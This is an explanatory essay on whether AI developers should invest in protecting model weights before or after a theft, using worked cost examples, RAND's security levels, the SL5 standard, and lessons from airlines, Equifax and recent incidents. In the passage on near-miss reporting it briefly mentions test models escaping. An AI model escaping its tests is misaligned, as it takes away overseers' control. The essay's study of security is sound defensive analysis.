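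An incident at one developer can also hurt its rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in the prospectus that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If so, each developer's security partly protects competitors who do not pay for it, which is another reason to expect underinvestment. It also gives developers a reason to share what they learn, as OpenAI did.

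The incidents do not seem to have deterred investors. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The next day, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares. At that price, its own 956 million shares would raise about $79 billion before fees. Buyers may have allowed for the incidents in the price, but a lack of funding was hardly forcing Anthropic to choose between security and growth.

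### How the missing figures limit the comparison

Anthropic could afford to spend more on security. It had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, before the share sale, according to the blogger thezvi, who quoted the prospectus. As with Target and Equifax, being able to spend more does not by itself show neglect.

Anthropic's August post does not give the cost of the April effort or the later measures, and the totals in the company's accounts are too large for such a cost to be visible. Rijo reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of $5.0 billion spent on short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. An extra $100 million for security would have equalled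 0.6 percent of third-quarter revenue.

Even Anthropic's accountants might disagree about what counts as security spending. Software that monitors every action a model takes needs computing power, and Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If 1 percent of that went to monitoring, a share invented here for illustration, the six-month total would be about $90 million. Anthropic could reasonably classify that as security, safety research or the ordinary cost of running a model. Equifax's technology programme was hard to classify for the same reason.

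The cost of a pause is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's computing cost about $344 million a week in that half-year. If a pause left 5 percent of that capacity idle for three weeks, it would waste about $52 million, but the company could avoid most of this by using the machines to serve customers. The main loss would then be time, which might matter more than money to a company racing its rivals.

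The timing of OpenAI's response in 2026 fits the older pattern fairly well, with a missed warning, an attack and then new controls. Anthropic fits it less well because it made a large effort first, though it also added controls where its own incidents had exposed a gap. Without the budgets for 2025 and 2026 and the plans that preceded them, outsiders cannot tell whether either company's total security spending jumped after July, or whether Anthropic spent more on the April effort than on everything that followed.

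Anthropic's share sale may not fill this gap. Once listed, Anthropic will be subject to the SEC's disclosure rule, which does not require companies to publish their security budgets. The rule should require Anthropic to report a material theft of its model weights. It may not cover more incidents like those in July, which put other people's systems at risk, because it defines an incident by the danger to the company's own systems and information.

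## Can a developer learn from a breach if stolen model weights cannot be recovered?

A developer can learn from a theft of its model weights, but it can use the lesson to protect only its later models. Waiting for a first theft before paying for strong security therefore makes sense only if that theft would be affordable. In the example below, waiting is cheaper only if a theft would cost less than about $2.1 billion, and a very capable model could do much more harm than that if stolen.

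### How much of the damage can anyone reverse?

| Loss | What someone can reverse | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Card numbers | Banks cancel the cards and issue new ones | Fraud committed before the cancellation |
| Control of software, as at SolarWinds | The supplier removes the hostile code and customers install a clean version | The intruders' copies of customers' secrets |
| Social Security numbers and birth dates | Very little, since the number is hard to change and the date is fixed | A risk of identity theft that can last for decades |
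| Model weights | Nothing in the thief's copy | Use of the model for as long as it is worth running |

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block users, watch for misuse and update the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and the thief can retrain that copy to remove the safeguards.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the policy research organisation RAND (2024) pointed out that someone with stolen weights needs only two more things, computing power to run the model and the model's architecture (the layout of its network). RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. The thief also avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million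 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

RAND noted that the weights of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked and could not be recovered. It cited Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak. Neither leak is known to have caused great harm, so a leak can be irreversible without being very damaging.

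### What learning from a breach requires

A firm can rely on its own breaches to teach it about security if:

- it can survive the losses;
- attacks happen often enough to show a pattern;
- it notices them;
- it still has something to protect afterwards.

Barth and colleagues' theorem on reactive security depends on similar assumptions. Theft of a very capable model may violate all of them.

Other industries have long faced the problem of survival. Tamuz (2004) explains in *Understanding Accident Precursors* that airlines and nuclear plants cannot learn by trial and error because the consequences of an accident are unacceptable. Accidents are also too rare to provide much data.

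A clean record is hard to interpret when thefts are rare. A developer facing a 26 percent yearly chance of theft would still have about a 5 percent chance of going ten years without one. Ten years without a theft therefore do little to rule out a risk that most managers would find alarming. More generally, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can reliably estimate the probability of events outside past experience without further assumptions about how likely such events are. A developer has to base those assumptions on something other than its own record.

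A developer that knows of no thefts may still have had a model stolen. Card thieves have to sell or use the numbers, which creates fraud that banks can trace, but a government that steals a model can run it in private. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also noted that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

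### The cost of waiting for the first theft

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer can prevent every theft of its model weights for $20 million a year, so protecting them from the start costs $200 million over ten years. Its managers think there is a 10 percent chance that a capable attacker has made it a target. If so, the developer faces a 20 percent chance of theft in each year without protection; otherwise, it faces none.

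The alternative is to wait for a theft, which would prove that the developer is a target, and then pay for protection in the years that are left. The chance of a theft within ten years is

0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.089.

A target that waits would pay for protection in about 5.5 of the ten years on average, which adds 0.1 × 5.5 × $20 million, or $11 million. If a theft costs L, the expected cost of waiting is therefore

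0.089L + $11 million.

| Cost of one theft | Protect from the start | Wait for the first theft |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $200 million | about $100 million |
| $2.1 billion | $200 million | about $200 million |
| $10 billion | $200 million | about $900 million |

If each theft costs $1 billion, learning from the first one is valuable. A target that never reacted would suffer an average of two thefts in ten years, so the expected cost of never reacting is 0.1 × 2 × $1 billion, or $200 million. Reacting to the first theft halves that to $100 million.

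But the saving comes entirely from preventing later thefts. If the first theft took everything worth stealing, a developer that never reacted would have an expected loss of $89 million. One that bought protection afterwards would spend another $11 million on average without preventing any further loss.

The $2.1 billion threshold also depends on two generous assumptions, that protection stops every theft and that the developer notices every theft. If protection stopped only three-quarters of thefts, waiting would be cheaper up to about $2.8 billion. If protection were perfect but the developer noticed only half of all thefts, it would suffer more of them before reacting, and the threshold would fall to about $1.5 billion.

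The conclusion can depend more on whose loss L measures than on either assumption. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. Waiting would save the developer's owners about $100 million in expectation, but it would cost everyone together about $700 million more than early protection, which would be a large underinvestment from society's point of view.

### Keeping the choice open

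Economists studied a similar problem in decisions about wild land. An owner who leaves the land alone can still build on it later, but building permanently destroys what was there. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this asymmetry adds to the value of preserving the land while its future worth is uncertain. Claude Henry published the same idea that year. The OECD calls this extra value quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when there is uncertainty, a decision cannot be undone and there is a chance to learn more.

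For a developer, the equivalent of preserving the land is to protect the weights first and decide later whether they need it. Suppose a free investigation lasting one year would show for certain whether the developer is a target. If it protects its weights during that year and continues only if it is a target, the expected cost is

$20 million + 0.1 × 9 × $20 million = $38 million.

If it leaves the weights unprotected during the investigation, it saves the first $20 million but risks a theft. The expected cost is

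0.1 × 0.2 × L + $18 million.

If a theft costs $1 billion, the two policies have the same expected cost. If it costs $10 billion, leaving the weights unprotected for that single year raises the expected cost from $38 million to $218 million.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two values that both appear in this example. The first is the value of learning. With a $10 billion loss, a developer that protects first gains $162 million from the investigation, because it would otherwise pay $200 million for ten years of protection. The second is the value of still having something to protect when the developer learns the result. With the same loss, a developer that will investigate anyway gains $180 million by protecting first.

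The same theory explains why the company in the earlier example by Gordon and colleagues did better by delaying its security spending. Paying the consultants' nonrefundable fee was the irreversible step, and the losses during the month of waiting were small. When the theft is the irreversible step instead, uncertainty is a reason to spend early.

In practice, both the theft and the spending can be irreversible. A developer can cancel a monitoring contract, but it cannot easily sell a building designed to hold model weights. If it spent the whole $200 million on such a building at the start, it would save nothing by learning a year later that nobody was interested in the weights. The case for protecting first is therefore strongest for measures the developer can later relax, such as limits on who may use the weights.

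### RAND's security levels and their successors

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common way to describe how well a model is protected. Based on consultations with more than 30 experts, it identified 38 ways of stealing weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
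| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
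| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought level 3 was enough to protect against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND did not say which models need which level, so a developer still has to estimate the harm a theft could do.

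The SL5 Task Force has since worked on the top level, level 5. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the group as an effort by about 40 people to give American developers the option of level 5 within three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, published in March 2026. It is designed to counter an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

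The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, because a developer that waited until it needed them would get them too late. Buildings have to meet standards like those for handling classified information. AI chips need security features that current chips only partly have, and designers settle such features years before a chip goes on sale. The group wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to.

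This is close to what the theory of option value recommends. A developer pays early for the parts with long lead times and postpones the parts it can add quickly, so it does not have to commit to the full cost until it knows more. But the preparations are expensive, and some of the money will be wasted if nobody ever needs level 5.

Protecting the weights still leaves other secrets exposed. A later RAND report applies the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. A rival that stole them would still have to pay for training, but the developer could not take the knowledge back.

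Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach the top security level. Private incentives are one reason to involve governments. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. A developer is in this position if a theft would cost it $1 billion out of a total loss of $10 billion.

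### Ageing models, later models and slower research

Stolen weights lose value as other models improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that openly available models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If a stolen model let its thief do $500 million of harm a month that no openly available model would allow, a theft on the day the developer finished the model would cause $2 billion of harm, and a theft three months later would cause $500 million. Even the immediate theft would fall just short of the $2.1 billion threshold.

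This is a serious objection to paying for long-term protection of any one model, but it is weaker when the harm happens quickly. A thief who uses the model to break into hospitals or steal military secrets has done lasting damage by the time open models catch up. The four-month figure is also an overall estimate, so the lag could be longer for a particular dangerous skill. It may also be longer for unreleased models that developers use internally.

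A lead of a few months could also grow. Thiergart and colleagues expect leading models to be most valuable for their developers' own AI research, and a government that stole such a model could use it to build a better one. The government's advantage would then not end when open models matched the stolen version.

A second objection is that developers keep producing new models, so there is always something left to protect. The worked example supports this, since learning from the first theft halved the expected cost when each theft cost $1 billion. But in that example, protection starts the year after the theft. If a developer needs three years to build its defences and finishes a new model every six months, it will produce about six more models before those defences are complete. Starting on the slow measures before any theft removes most of that delay.

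The objection that heavy security slows research may be the hardest to answer. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access to them, while others called that limit unnecessary or unrealistic. The draft level 5 standard would require large transfers between secure sites to be made on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

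Strict security can cost far more in lost research time than in guards and equipment. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on research and strict security makes that research 10 percent less productive. This adds $200 million a year to the $20 million cost of protection, and waiting for a theft becomes cheaper unless the theft would cause losses of more than about $23 billion. A developer that expects security to put it behind less careful rivals might estimate an even higher cost for security.

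The loss of research time may be smaller, because much of it depends on how staff access the weights. RAND recommended software interfaces that let researchers run experiments without being able to copy the model. The cheaper levels also slow research much less. A large loss of research time is therefore a good reason to delay the full set of level 5 measures for a model whose theft would do modest harm, but not to neglect levels 1 and 2.

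### Learning without suffering a theft

The least damaging theft for a developer to learn from is one that failed. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, describe two ways organisations can learn when they have little experience to draw on. The first is to examine a single event in detail, which the Flight Safety Foundation (2022) describes as treating the event as a story and not as one data point. The second is to imagine or simulate events that nearly happened or could have happened. March and colleagues warn that neither method guarantees valid conclusions, since people can agree on a wrong explanation.

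Airlines make heavy use of reports about near misses. In the American system that Tamuz describes, pilots report dangerous incidents voluntarily and in confidence. They also get limited immunity, so a pilot who reports a possible rule violation is not barred from flying because of it. AI developers could share reports of failed break-ins and escaped test models in a similar way, but there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess who had sent an anonymous report.

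Reports help only if they reach someone who acts on them. Analysts of the pilots' reports noticed that skilled crews had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the required distance. The warning did not reach the right officials, and the regulator made no change until after several accidents. OpenAI had the same kind of failure in May 2026, when a warning was not escalated.

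Managers may also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. An attack that stopped one step short of the weights could be evidence that the defences work or that they nearly failed. Fear of blame makes honest reporting less likely, as security chiefs argued after the SEC used SolarWinds' working documents against the company.

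Some defences can turn a theft into a near miss. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets no more than ten gigabytes leave the secure system each day. Copying the whole model would take 200 days, which gives staff time to notice, and a partial copy is probably of little use. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and a severe obstacle to normal work.

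Adversarial testing deliberately produces failures that a developer can learn from. At RAND's level 4, the developer's own testers repeatedly try to steal the weights. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked standards for top-level testing of this kind as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. Gekker and two of his co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, though RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. A successful test attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is weaker evidence of safety because the most capable states have methods that testers may never have seen.

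A developer can learn from testing that it is vulnerable, but not whether anyone is trying to steal its weights. To learn that, it needs intelligence about attackers, some of which only governments have. In the worked example, knowing for certain at the start whether it was a target would cut the developer's expected cost to $20 million. That information would be worth up to $80 million if a theft cost $1 billion, and up to $180 million if it cost $10 billion. Real intelligence is less certain and so worth less, but judging by these sums, governments could still help a great deal by sharing what they know.

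A developer can also learn from rivals' incidents. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, for example, led Anthropic to review its own tests. Suppose ten similar developers are all targets, each with a 20 percent yearly chance of theft. If each learns only from its own loss, they will suffer about nine thefts in ten years. If all of them adopt protection at the end of the first year in which anyone reports a theft, they will suffer about two. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked sharing incidents and intelligence second in importance, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. But learning from shared incidents still requires at least one theft, which is too many if a single theft could be catastrophic.

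Without waiting for a breach, an auditor can check whether a developer has the security measures it claims to have, using RAND's security levels as a checklist. RAND warned that such a list can distract a security team from its own organisation's weak points. Equifax's experience suggests that audits also need follow-up, since its 2015 audit found the right problem but nobody made sure that managers fixed it.

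Insurance could also bring in outside experience. An insurer that covers many firms sees more losses than any one of them and can charge careless customers more. But insurers have little experience with AI losses, and Anthropic questions in its prospectus whether they have the expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News. An insurer with no record of claims has to guess the price, and even a full payment would not retrieve the weights.

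A legal minimum does not depend on anyone's losses either, and is the only one of these substitutes that can make a developer pay for protection its owners do not need. It also reduces the disadvantage of being more careful than a rival, at least among developers under the same law. Hastings and Sethumadhavan's simulation suggested that a minimum has to be high enough to discourage attackers, and the interviews with security managers showed that many firms treat the legal minimum as a target. If lawmakers set it at level 2, some developers would probably stop there. If they required level 5 for every model, they would heavily burden research to protect many models that are not worth a state's effort to steal. A minimum tied to what each model can do would avoid both problems, but lawmakers would have to announce it years before such models exist, because the secure buildings and chips take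 that long to produce.
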